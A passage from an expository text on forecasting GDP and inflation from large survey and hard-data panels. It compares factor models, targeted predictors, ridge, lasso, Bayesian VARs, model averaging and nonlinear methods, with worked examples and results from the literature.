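Stock and Watson tested these methods on 215 monthly American series, forecasting eight variables over 1970–98. For output, income, sales and employment, using two factors did about as well as choosing the number with the BIC. For growth in industrial production over the next 12 months, the RMSE relative to an autoregression was 1.01 with one factor and 0.74 with two (the square roots of the published ratios of mean squared errors). The factor with the largest variance mostly followed output and employment, which overlap with the past growth already in the core model. The useful addition was a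 smaller factor related to interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation.

For consumer price inflation over 12 months, forecasts using one factor and past inflation had a relative RMSE of 0.80. Without past inflation, forecasts using factors had a relative RMSE of 1.14, so the factors could not replace past inflation.

These are large gains, but they come from fully revised data. The panel was also nearly all hard data, with only seven purchasing managers' indices among the 215 series, so the results support the method but provide little evidence about surveys.

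Since a minor factor can matter more than the dominant one, some forecasters do not choose factors in order of size. In *Forecasting by factors, by variables, by both or neither?*, Castle, Clements and Hendry use an automatic search to choose among all the principal components by how well they explain GDP. But with more candidates, a useless one is more likely to fit by chance.

### Filling the gaps

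Principal components need a complete table of data, and survey panels rarely provide one. The KOF institute in Switzerland asks some questions only once a quarter and added others to its questionnaires after 1995. To avoid discarding such series, Stock and Watson use the *expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm*, which alternates between filling the gaps and re-estimating the factors:

1. Estimate the factors from the series without gaps, and the loadings of the other series from the values they do have.
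2. Fill each gap with the model's prediction, λᵢFₜ.
3. Re-estimate the factors and loadings from the completed table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

When a quarterly figure is an average over three months, the algorithm also adjusts the monthly predictions so that their average matches it. For example, if the model predicts monthly values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, which average 0.5, but the published quarterly value is 0.6, the algorithm adds 0.1 to each month, giving 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. If the quarterly question is about the situation on a single date, the algorithm assigns the answer to the month containing that date and treats the other two months as missing.

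The values that step 2 fills in fit the model perfectly, so they add nothing to the sum of squares, and the final estimates depend only on the observed data. For industrial production 12 months ahead, Stock and Watson got a relative RMSE of 0.75 from all 215 series with the gaps filled, compared with 0.82 from the 149 complete series. Part of that improvement may come from what the 66 extra series measure.

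Kaufmann and Scheufele, who used the algorithm on the Swiss panel, note that it ignores persistence, the tendency of a series that was unusually high last month to be high this month too. This shortcoming matters most when a large share of the data is missing. Dynamic factor models, which forecasters estimate with the Kalman filter, do use persistence.

### When another series helps

Suppose N series contain the same signal. Each has noise with a variance of 1, and the noise in any two of them has correlation r. In this symmetrical case the principal component is proportional to the plain average of the series. The noise in the average is (e₁ + … + e_N)/N. Its variance is a sum of N variances, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to r, all divided by N²:

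[N + N(N − 1)r] / N² = (1 − r)/N + r

| Number of series | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.525 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.503 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 |

If the noise is independent across series, a forecaster can remove nearly all of it by adding series. If the noise has a correlation of only 0.2 between series, the variance never falls below 0.2, and 200 series leave slightly more noise than five series with independent noise.

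The effect on forecasts is even smaller. Suppose the signal also has a variance of 1 and would explain half the variance of GDP growth if measured perfectly. An average with noise variance v then explains a share 0.5/(1 + v) of the variance of GDP growth. This share is 40.3% with 20 series and 41.5% with 200, so the extra 180 series raise it by about one percentage point.

A forecaster who already has 20 series from one survey may gain more from a single index produced by a different institute than from many further questions in the same questionnaire. If the 20 series with r = 0.2 are joined by one with the same signal and as much noise, but noise unrelated to the others, the noise variance of the average falls from 0.24 to (400 × 0.24 + 1)/441, which is 0.22. The same reduction would take another 20 series of the original kind.

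Extra series can also make the average worse, because noisy series get weight too. If the noise is independent across series, adding one to an average of N equally noisy series helps only if its noise variance is less than 2 + 1/N times theirs. Near-copies of a series already in the average can do more damage. For example, averaging ten series with independent noise of variance 1 gives a noise variance of 0.10. Adding ten copies of one of them gives that series 11/20 of the weight and raises the variance to 0.325.

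Survey series are especially likely to have correlated noise, because the same firms answer every question. If the answers to two questions have a correlation of 0.5 across firms, the sampling errors of the two balances in a random sample also have a correlation of 0.5, because both come from the same chance mix of firms. A larger sample makes both errors smaller but leaves their correlation unchanged. Noise can also be correlated because one event affects several answers. A manager who has just lost a big contract will probably report lower orders, lower output and plans to cut staff, and alarming news can make the answers to every question more pessimistic in the same week. If such a change in mood moves all the series equally without affecting the economy, no statistical method can separate it from the signal using those series alone.

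In *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, Boivin and Ng (2006) removed six common factors from American data and found that the remaining noise in the purchasing managers' production index had a correlation of 0.82 with the noise in the new orders index. Some of this correlation may reflect a real manufacturing cycle that the six factors missed. But for forecasting anything broader than manufacturing, the two indices contain much less information than two independent series would.

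### When fewer series forecast better

Boivin and Ng asked whether a smaller panel would forecast as well. They started with 147 monthly series similar to Stock and Watson's and forecast the same eight variables 12 months ahead, from 1971 to 1997. In one experiment they dropped, for each series, the two others whose noise was most correlated with its own, which left 33 series. The table gives average forecast errors relative to an autoregression with four lags (judging by their size, these are probably mean squared errors).

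| Series used for the factors | Number | Four activity variables | Four price indices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 147 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| All, with less weight on those with correlated noise | 147 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Screened once, on the full sample | 33 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Screened again at each forecast date | 33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Output, employment, sales and consumption | 60 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
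| Interest rates, exchange rates, money and prices | 46 | 0.63 | 1.05 |

Factors from 33 screened series matched or beat factors from all 147. The paper concludes more generally that about 40 series often suffice, which is supported by its simulations. With two true factors, 40 informative series recovered 94% of the factors' variation, compared with 95.5% for 100 series.

This screening rule is less convincing. The 33 series in the third row were chosen using correlations over the whole sample, which a forecaster in 1971 could not have known, and most of the advantage disappears when the screening uses only past data. Keeping 71 series gave 0.86 for the activity variables, worse than keeping 33 or 147. When Boivin and Ng removed three factors instead of six before measuring the correlations, the full-sample rule scored 0.94. Reducing the weight of series with correlated noise was more reliable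 than dropping them. Across forecasts of all 147 series, the weighted factors beat the unweighted ones in about 65% of cases.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of *oversampling*, which means including many series from one part of the economy. A block of n standardised series with correlation ρ between every pair has a common component with variance 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Suppose a panel contains production in 24 branches of manufacturing, with correlations of 0.4, and price expectations in four sectors, with correlations of 0.8. The variances are 10.2 for production and 3.4 for price expectations. If the two blocks are unrelated, the largest factor consists entirely of production. With only six branches, the production variance would be 3.0, and the largest factor would consist entirely of price expectations. The largest factor can therefore change with how finely statisticians divide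 manufacturing, even if the economy stays the same. In real panels the blocks are related, so adding branches tilts the factor towards manufacturing rather than switching it completely.

Boivin and Ng simulated a target that depended on one factor. A one-factor forecast based on 20 series driven by that factor had an error of 0.28, on a scale where about 1 means the factor is useless. When they added 20 series that responded more strongly to an unrelated factor, the error rose to 1.07. Using two factors reduced it to 0.30. Adding such series therefore does little harm if the forecaster uses enough factors, but each factor adds a coefficient to estimate.

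Another solution is to extract factors from each group of series separately. Boivin and Ng extracted one factor each from activity series, from financial and price series, and from volatile series such as orders and share prices. Forecasts of the activity variables scored 0.68, better than with the whole panel, but forecasts of prices scored 0.85, slightly worse. In *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?*, Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026) use six groups, one of which holds all their soft data. This keeps a small set of surveys and news indices from being outweighed by more than 130 hard series.

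Dynamic factor models can have the same problem as principal components. Alvarez, Camacho and Perez-Quiros ran simulations in *Finite Sample Performance of Small versus Large Scale Dynamic Factor Models* and found that small models beat large ones when noise was highly correlated within categories or when one category had too many series. The advantage was greatest when the factors or the noise were very persistent. This is a warning for survey forecasters, because a pessimistic firm often stays pessimistic for months.

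### Using the target to build the factors

Principal components give the same factors whether the target is GDP or inflation. Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, tailor the factors to the target by screening the series first. For each series, they regress the target on its own past values and an earlier value of that series. They keep the series if its t-statistic is above a threshold such as 1.65 in absolute value, then extract principal components from the series they kept. Including the target's past values helps screen out series that merely repeat them and would add nothing to the core model.

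This procedure tests each series separately, so it tends to keep groups of similar series. If new orders in one branch of manufacturing pass the test, orders in many other branches probably will too, and their noise is correlated. Bai and Ng therefore also ranked the series jointly, using a method related to the lasso (which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero), and estimated factors from the top 30.

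They tested both approaches on American consumer price inflation, with 132 candidate series and forecasts from 1970 to 2003. Targeting improved on ordinary factors at every horizon. For horizons of six months to two years, the best version chose its 30 predictors from the series and their squares, and typically lowered the relative mean squared error by around 0.1. The chosen series changed with the horizon and the sample period, which a fixed panel would miss. For forecasts one month ahead, interest rates dominated, followed by real-economy series that included the purchasing managers' index and its components for new orders and supplier deliveries. For 12 months ahead, housing and employment series were more prominent.

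Screening uses the target to choose the series, so it can overfit before the forecasting regression is run. Of 1,000 worthless series, about 100 would pass a threshold of 1.65. These 100 have in common a slight chance correlation with the target, which principal components would extract as a factor. With 100 quarters of data, the largest factor would explain roughly 70% of the target's past variance and none of its future variance. The BIC would not prevent this, because it also relies on the fit to past data. *Forecasting with Many Predictors Allowing for Non linearity* (2020) makes the related point that the usual 5% or 10% significance level is probably inadequate when there are very many candidates.

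*Partial least squares* keeps every series but weights it by its covariance with the target. For standardised series, the factor is

Fₜ = r₁X₁ₜ + r₂X₂ₜ + … + r_N X_Nₜ

where rᵢ is the correlation between series i and the later value of the target. To get another factor, the forecaster removes from the series and the target whatever this one explains, and repeats the calculation on what is left. Carrasco and Rossi treat the method as an alternative to principal components and to ridge regression, which keeps all the series and shrinks their coefficients.

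A factor that weights each series by its correlation with the target can overfit badly, because even accidental correlations get weights that improve the fit. With N independent series that have no predictive value and T observations, a single factor explains about N/(N + T) of the target's variance in the estimation sample. For 200 series and 100 quarters, that is about two-thirds. Real survey series move together more than independent series do, so the danger is smaller.

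To construct *scaled principal components*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaled PCA*, regress the target on each standardised series separately, multiply the series by its slope, and then extract principal components as usual. A series strongly related to the target therefore has a larger variance and more influence on the factor. For example, over 100 quarters, a series unrelated to the target would typically show a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, by chance. After scaling, a series with a correlation of 0.5 would have 25 times the variance of the unrelated one, whereas ordinary principal components would give both series equal variance at the start.

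Huang and colleagues show that their forecasts beat those from ordinary principal components under certain conditions on the data, and they report generally better results in a macroeconomic application. However, one extreme quarter can dominate the estimated slopes. In German data, a series that happened to plunge in the first quarter of 2009 would get a large slope even if it was useless in every other year. In an earlier paper with the same title, on forecasting bond returns, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found that scaling, targeting and partial least squares gave similar results, so using the target at all may matter more than which of the three methods is chosen.

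Targeting can also fail when there is plenty of data and no overfitting. In *Prediction When Factors are Weak*, Giglio, Xiu and Zhang give two examples that are easy to adapt to surveys.

In one example, the target depends on a general business cycle that moves every series and on a second factor, such as credit conditions, that affects only a few. The cycle makes every series correlate with the target, so they all pass the screening, and principal components miss the credit factor just as they would have without screening. Partial least squares also misses a factor this weak.

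In the other example, the target is domestic demand. Half the series move with the sum of domestic and export demand, and the other half with export demand alone. If the two kinds of demand are unrelated, the export series have no correlation with the target, and screening removes them. But the forecaster needs them to subtract export demand from the series that mix the two. Without them, the best factor is the sum, which explains only half the variance of domestic demand if the two kinds of demand are equally variable.

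Giglio and colleagues propose screening repeatedly. The forecaster selects the series most correlated with the target, extracts one factor, removes its influence from the target and from all the series, including those not selected, and then screens again using what is left. In the example with credit conditions, the first factor captures the business cycle, and the second round can then pick out the few series that reflect credit. The forecaster has to choose how many series to keep in each round and when to stop, and knowledge of later outcomes can easily influence those choices.

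Newer methods combine these steps. Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Forecasting economic time series in the presence of weak factors*, scale the series by their slopes and add at least one more step that uses the target. *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a procedure that screens the series, scales them, extracts principal components and then applies the lasso to the factors. Three of those four steps use the target, so an out-of-sample test has to repeat all of them at every forecast date.

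## Keeping all the series and shrinking their coefficients

A forecaster can put every survey series into the forecasting regression and limit the size of the coefficients, instead of first compressing the series with a factor model. *Shrinkage* methods do this by adding a penalty for large coefficients to the sum of squared errors, so a series gets a large coefficient only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The estimates are biased towards zero, but they vary less from sample to sample.

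Suppose a survey question has a true coefficient of 0.1, and the least squares estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The expected squared error in the coefficient is 0.01 whether the forecaster keeps the estimate or drops the series. Halving the estimate leaves a bias of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05, which reduces the expected squared error to 0.005. Many detailed survey questions are probably like this one, informative enough to keep even though their coefficients can't be estimated precisely.

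### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

The three most common methods differ only in the penalty. Writing Xₜβ for the sum of all the series in period t, each multiplied by its coefficient, they minimise:

- Ridge: Σₜ (yₜ − Xₜβ)² + λ Σᵢ βᵢ²
- Lasso: Σₜ (yₜ − Xₜβ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|
- Elastic net: Σₜ (yₜ − Xₜβ)² + λ Σᵢ [α|βᵢ| + (1 − α)βᵢ²]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. Forecasters standardise the series first, because otherwise the penalty would depend on their units. They can also leave the coefficients of the core model unpenalised. A very large λ then gives the core model, and the extra series gain influence gradually as λ falls.

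With 100 quarters of data and uncorrelated series, the penalties change the least squares estimates like this:

| Least squares | Ridge (λ = 25) | Lasso (λ = 20) | Elastic net (λ = 25, α = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge multiplies every coefficient by 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. Lasso moves each coefficient 0.10 towards zero and sets any smaller than that in absolute value to zero. Ridge keeps small coefficients because its penalty depends on their squares, which are almost zero. Lasso's penalty rises as much for the first 0.01 of a coefficient as for any later 0.01, so it can remove small coefficients.

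### Penalties as prior beliefs

Each penalty corresponds to a *prior*, the Bayesian term for a belief about the coefficients before seeing the data. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, use this to compare ridge and lasso as two forms of Bayesian regression. Suppose the forecast errors are normal with variance σ², and the forecaster believes that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The most probable coefficients, given the data, are those that minimise

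Σₜ (yₜ − Xₜβ)² / σ² + Σᵢ βᵢ² / τ²

Multiplying by σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². For example, if the unpredictable part of growth has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 points and the forecaster expects a typical coefficient size τ of about 0.05, then λ is 0.25/0.0025 = 100.

Lasso corresponds to a double-exponential prior, which has a sharper peak at zero and fatter tails than ridge's normal prior. It suits a forecaster who thinks that most series are nearly useless and a few matter a lot. The elastic net's prior is the product of the ridge and lasso priors, rescaled. The lasso prior gives zero probability to a coefficient being exactly zero. Lasso still produces zeros because its estimates are the most probable set of coefficients under the posterior distribution. Averaging the coefficients over that distribution would produce no exact zeros.

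The prior also explains why λ should rise with the number of series. It implies that N standardised series jointly explain a share Nτ²/(Nτ² + σ²) of the target's variance. In the example, that share is 17% for 20 series but 67% for 200, which is implausible if the extra 180 are mostly finer breakdowns of the same questions. Keeping the share at 17% requires a tenfold increase in λ. De Mol and colleagues proved that when a few common factors drive the panel, ridge forecasts approach the best possible ones as the panel and the sample grow. This holds if λ rises in proportion to the number of series and also rises with the sample length, but more slowly than the length itself.

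### How ridge resembles a factor regression

Ridge looks very different from a regression on a few factors, but the two methods treat the data in similar ways. Any set of series can be rewritten as its principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other. Rewriting the regression this way leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged, so ridge works on each component separately. If b̂ is the least squares coefficient on a component and d² is the component's sum of squares over the sample, ridge minimises

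d²(b − b̂)² + λb²

and the solution is b = b̂ × d²/(d² + λ). A factor regression keeps b̂ whole for the components it includes and drops the rest. With λ = 10:

| Component's d² | Ridge multiplier | Factor regression with two factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 |

Ridge therefore relies mostly on the same large components, but it shrinks the coefficients on the smaller ones toward zero instead of dropping them. The multipliers add up to 1.5, and statisticians call this sum the effective number of coefficients.

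This gradual fading is a drawback when there are many minor components. For example, with 24 manufacturing branches, a correlation of 0.4 between every pair and 100 quarters of data, the main component has a d² of 1,020 and the other 23 have 60 each. With λ = 240, ridge multiplies the coefficient on the main component by 0.81 and the others by 0.20, so the minor components together still account for 4.6 effective coefficients. A larger λ would shrink them more, but it would also shrink the main one further. A factor regression avoids this trade-off if one factor is enough.

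Principal components regression drops components with low variance, and ridge regression shrinks their coefficients heavily, so both forecast badly if the target depends on one of these components. A forecaster can instead apply lasso to the principal components, which keeps those with large coefficients, whatever their variance.

De Mol and colleagues compared the methods on 131 monthly US series, including some surveys. They forecast industrial production and consumer price inflation 12 months ahead, each time using the latest ten years of data. The table shows each method's RMSE at its best setting, relative to that of a random walk with drift. These figures are the square roots of the published ratios.

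| Method | Production, 1971–2002 | 1971–84 | 1985–2002 | Inflation, 1971–2002 | 1971–84 | 1985–2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal components (10 for production, 3 for inflation) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Ridge | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Lasso (10 series) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 1.07 |

Ridge, lasso and principal components performed similarly over the whole period, and their forecasts moved together. Ridge forecasts had a correlation with the principal component forecasts of 0.93 for production and 0.92 for inflation. For lasso the paper gives 0.85 for both targets, but its two rows of lasso correlations are identical throughout, so one may be a misprint. The settings were chosen with hindsight, but neighbouring settings did nearly as well.

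The results differ more between periods than between methods. All the gains came before 1985, and after that none of these versions beat the random walk. A heavier ridge penalty would have given a small gain for inflation, with a relative RMSE of about 0.97.

*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2019) makes a broader comparison on 134 American series, with forecasts from 1980 to 2017. It covers industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and an interest rate spread at horizons from one month to two years. On average, ridge, lasso and the elastic net did no better than a standard factor model. Some individual results differed. For instance, the best forecasts of industrial production one and three months ahead came from penalised regressions on all the principal components.

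### Why a list of selected indicators proves little

Lasso produces a conveniently short list of indicators, but with survey data the list is fragile. Suppose two questions get identical answers and their coefficients should sum to 0.4. Ridge gives each question 0.2, because 0.2² + 0.2² is smaller than 0.4². Lasso's penalty is the same however the 0.4 is divided, so its objective does not determine the split.

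When two survey questions get nearly identical answers, which one lasso selects depends on chance. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and true correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 with GDP growth. The weaker question would have the higher correlation with growth in almost 25% of samples of 100 independent quarters. As the penalty falls, lasso gives its first non-zero coefficient to the series with the highest correlation. It then leaves the near-duplicate at zero unless the penalty is light. The elastic net is more stable because its squared term favours splitting the coefficient between the two series.

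De Mol and colleagues saw this instability when they compared the roughly ten series that lasso selected at the start of the test period with those it selected at the end. The two lists differed, although the series mostly came from the same broad categories. Some were sectoral or regional series that few economists would have put in a small model. The forecasts were still about as good as those from principal components, because any one of several similar series can capture the movement they share.

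If a lasso selects new orders in the chemical industry and drops new orders in machinery, that is weak evidence that chemicals matter more. The evidence is stronger if the lasso keeps selecting the same question, or at least the same survey, as the sample moves forward.

A forecaster who wants to choose among surveys can penalise groups of coefficients instead. In *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2023), a review of the field, the main example is the *sparse-group lasso*. Its penalty is

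λ [γ Σᵢ |βᵢ| + (1 − γ) Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} βᵢ²)]

where γ sets the mixture and g runs over the groups. The square root term can set a whole group to zero at once, and the other term can remove single coefficients within a group. Babii and colleagues put all the monthly lags of one indicator in a group, so the method keeps or drops the indicator as a whole. Grouping all the branches that answer the same question would work in the same way.

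### Bayesian vector autoregressions with up to 131 variables

Forecasters who need several targets at once often use a *vector autoregression* (VAR), which has one equation for each variable and puts past values of all the variables in every equation:

Yₜ = c + A₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + AₚYₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Here Yₜ is the list of variables, and each A is a table of coefficients. With 131 variables and 13 monthly lags, each equation has 1,704 coefficients, including the constant. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions*, estimated such a model on 120 months of data at a time.

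They used the *Minnesota prior*, which shrinks each equation towards a random walk with drift. The prior mean is one for the coefficient on a variable's own latest value and zero for all the others. For variables that tend to return to an average, as survey balances usually do, the prior mean is zero for that coefficient too. Apart from an adjustment for units, the prior standard deviation of a coefficient on lag k is τ/k, so coefficients on older values are shrunk more.

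Bańbura and colleagues shrank the coefficients more as the model grew. They chose τ so that every model fitted the data from the 1960s as closely as a three-variable model without shrinkage. In their baseline version τ was 0.108 with 20 variables and 0.035 with 131. The equivalent ridge penalty is proportional to 1/τ², so it was about 9.5 times as large in the larger model.

The table gives the RMSE relative to a random walk with drift for 1971–2003, again taken as the square roots of the published ratios. The figures are for the version with an extra prior on the sums of coefficients, which generally forecast best.

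| Target and horizon | 3 variables | 7 | 20 | 131 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment, 3 months | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consumer prices, 3 months | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Going from 3 to 20 variables produced 73% to 92% of the total reduction in RMSE, and Bańbura and colleagues concluded that forecasters have little need for more. Their conclusion is convincing for prices, but for employment three months ahead, adding the last 111 series lowered the RMSE by another 14%.

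The 20 variables include no survey index, while the 131 include surveys and many sectoral, regional and financial series. The extra gain for employment could come from surveys, but the test does not separate their effect from that of the other series. It also does not account for the advantage of surveys being published early, which Bańbura and colleagues mention as a possible reason to include them.

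The smallest model is also a weak benchmark because it has 13 lags and no shrinkage. When the number of lags was instead selected using the Bayesian information criterion, the three-variable model's relative RMSE for prices 12 months ahead fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Using fewer lags with the same three variables therefore achieved more than half of the apparent gain from 131 variables. For employment at that horizon, fewer lags made the forecasts slightly worse.

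### A few series or many?

A *sparse* model sets most coefficients to exactly zero, while a *dense* one gives many series small coefficients. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested which kind suits economic data, using a prior that allows both. Each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q, and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with variance σ²γ². A low q means a sparse model, and a low γ² means strong shrinkage. They estimated q and γ² from the data.

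They applied the model to six datasets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics. Only one, on American crime rates, pointed clearly to a sparse model. In the dataset closest to survey forecasting, they predicted monthly growth in American industrial production from 130 series. The most probable value of q was about 0.23, or about 30 series. But the data did not identify which 30, and the model did not consistently exclude any series. Giannone and colleagues conclude that the best prediction is a weighted average over many models, and that a single sparse model gives an "illusion of sparsity".

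The data rarely single out one model because many survey questions are near-duplicates. Suppose a regression on five survey questions explains 30% of the variance of growth over 100 quarters, and replacing one question with a near-duplicate lowers this to 29.5%. The ratio of the two likelihoods is (0.705/0.700)⁵⁰, or about 1.4, so the data favour the first model only slightly. If each question has ten close versions, 100,000 models fit about equally well.

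Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, responded to an earlier version of the paper, arguing that the prior itself produces dense results because it cannot distinguish a coefficient of zero from one very close to it. In a dataset on growth across countries, the model included one predictor 62% of the time, although its coefficient was as likely to be negative as positive. They also added two series of random numbers to each dataset. In the industrial production data, the model included them 12% and 21% of the time. Fava and Lopes consider these rates reasonable, but they are not far below the average of about 23% for the real series. When they replaced the normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one, the model selected fewer predictors.

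Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the assumed distribution of the non-zero coefficients. In their simulations, the method generally recovered the true share of useful predictors even when that assumption was wrong, unless the predictors explained very little. It could wrongly indicate a dense model when the true model was sparse and its few useful predictors were highly correlated with many useless ones, as may well be the case in survey panels. This error matters less for forecasting than for interpreting the coefficients, because a coefficient very near zero gives almost the same forecast as zero.

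Comparing forecasts is therefore more informative, though the results are mixed. Giannone and colleagues report that their model forecast better than sparse models in all six applications. In the tests by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, choosing a sparse model could lower the out-of-sample R² (one minus the mean squared error divided by the target's variance) by up to 20 percentage points.

By contrast, *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* (2019), which forecasts GDP components from more than 2,000 series, reports that several versions of lasso gave significantly better nowcasts of investment than two kinds of factor model. The factor models fell behind mainly in 2008–14, so much of the advantage may come from that unusual period. *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2019) reports that setting small coefficients to zero often improved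 forecasts considerably in models with 20 variables but made little difference in small models. In recessions, the sparse models gave worse probability forecasts, possibly because they understated the uncertainty.

Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, found that whether a sparse or a dense model forecast better depended on the variable and the period. For a large survey panel, a dense model seems the safer default, because many survey questions are near-duplicates. A sparse model is more attractive when the target probably depends on a few specialised questions, such as firms' price expectations when forecasting inflation.

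### Choosing the penalty

Forecasters usually choose λ by *validation*. They hold back some past outcomes, forecast them with each candidate value of λ, and keep the value with the smallest errors. They cannot choose λ by how well the model fits the estimation sample, because λ = 0 always fits best.

With 100 quarters of data, a forecaster can choose the penalty λ by using each candidate value to forecast each of the last 25 quarters from only the quarters before it. The forecaster then takes the λ with the lowest RMSE, re-estimates the model on all 100 quarters and forecasts quarter 101. The weakness of this method is that, with only 25 validation quarters, one crisis can determine which λ is chosen.

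*K-fold cross-validation* uses the data more fully. It divides the sample into, say, five parts, hides each part in turn and estimates the model on the other four, including later periods. Babii and colleagues explain that this is valid for autoregressive models with independent errors but fails when errors are correlated over time. The hidden outcomes then share shocks with neighbouring periods in the estimation sample, so an overfitted model can look accurate. The overlap is extreme when the target is growth over the next 12 months, measured every month, because neighbouring values have 11 months in common. Babii and colleagues recommend leaving a gap on each side of the hidden observations. With a 12-month target, the gap should be at least 11 months.

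Despite this problem, K-fold validation did better on average than time-ordered validation in the tests by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. Their time-ordered version used only the last quarter of each estimation sample, so its choices were more erratic. Adding a gap should reduce the leakage while preserving much of K-fold's advantage. Time-ordered validation may still be preferable if the link between surveys and the target has changed recently. De Mol and colleagues avoided validation for ridge by choosing λ from the fit in the 1960s and keeping it fixed. Bańbura and colleagues did much the same.

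### Averaging many small models

A forecaster can also estimate a separate small model for each series and average the forecasts. This needs no λ, but it is a form of shrinkage too. Suppose each model regresses the standardised target on one standardised series. The coefficient is then the correlation rᵢ, and the equal-weighted average of N forecasts is

(1/N) Σᵢ rᵢXᵢₜ

The simple average of the single-series forecasts is the factor from partial least squares with its coefficient fixed at 1/N instead of estimated. If all the series are copies of one another, the average equals the least squares forecast from that one series, as it should. If they are uncorrelated, each series should have the coefficient rᵢ, but averaging makes it N times too small. Simple averaging therefore works much better for near-duplicate survey questions than for indicators with separate information.

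Slightly larger models reduce this excessive caution. *Complete subset regression*, which Elliott, Gargano and Timmermann proposed in 2013, averages the forecasts from every model with a given number of predictors. With 200 series and three predictors in each model, there are 1,313,400 regressions, so a forecaster would average a random sample of them.

Forecasters can also give more weight to models that have performed well. Gruber and Kastner found that *dynamic model averaging*, which updates the weights over time, could combine the strengths of sparse and dense models. But estimating a separate weight for each of many forecasts brings back the problem of too many coefficients, so equal weights are a sensible starting point.

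*Bagging* creates the variety by drawing many artificial samples from the original data. The forecaster estimates the model on each sample and averages the forecasts. With time series, Babii and colleagues recommend drawing blocks of neighbouring periods, because drawing single periods would destroy the links between them.

### What nonlinear methods add

In all the models so far, a one-point fall in a survey index has the same effect whether the index starts at 60 or at 48. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested two methods that relax this assumption. A *random forest* averages the forecasts of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree splits past periods into groups by thresholds, such as whether a factor is below −1, and predicts the average outcome in the group that current conditions fall into. *Kernel ridge regression* bases its forecast on how closely current conditions resemble each past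 period, and uses a ridge penalty to limit overfitting.

Nonlinearity produced the largest gains in the study. It improved forecasts of all five targets and raised the out-of-sample R² by up to 23 percentage points. The gains generally grew with the horizon, but kernel ridge could make forecasts worse at very short horizons. The gains were also larger when economic uncertainty was high, when financial conditions were tight and when housing bubbles burst. The best general approach was to extract factors from the large panel and then apply a nonlinear method to them.

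Adding the other series to past values of the target also helped on average, mostly at longer horizons. Housing starts were an exception in the last 20 years of the test. For inflation 3, 9 and 12 months ahead, random forests beat an autoregression significantly even when they used only past inflation, so a gain from machine learning need not mean that the extra series were useful.

These results may not carry over fully to a survey panel. Most of the 134 series were hard data, and the factors mixed them with the surveys, so the study does not show whether the surveys themselves have nonlinear effects. The main test used monthly data, with 456 forecasts at each horizon. A check on quarterly American data, including GDP, gave similar results, but the gains were smaller in Canada. Babii and colleagues caution that flexible methods have many parameters to fit, and that evidence for nonlinearity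 is often weak in noisy data. With only 70 or 100 quarters of survey data, a forecaster has few episodes to learn a threshold from. A random forest of the kind described here also predicts an average of past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a fall in GDP deeper than any in its estimation sample.

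## How much of the surveys' value comes from early publication

Most of the large-model tests described so far treat all series for a month as if they came out on the same day, although forecasters usually have the survey results several weeks before the production figures. The tests may therefore understate how useful surveys are in practice. But if surveys are useful only because they are early, they stop being useful once hard data for the same months come out.

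### One quarter's calendar

*The value of hard and soft data for short-term forecasting of GDP* (Keeney, Kennedy and Liebermann, 2012), a letter for the Central Bank of Ireland, sets out the euro area release calendar for the third quarter of 2012. The PMI came out at the end of each month, industrial production about a month and a half after the month ended, and the first GDP estimate six weeks after the quarter ended.

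They also measured how useful each release was by nowcasting GDP with small vector autoregressions that contained production, the PMI or both, using only the months of data available at each date. The last three columns give the RMSE in percentage points for nowcasts from the first quarter of 2003 to the first quarter of 2012.

| Date | Latest PMI | Latest production | Latest GDP | Production only | PMI only | Both |
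| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
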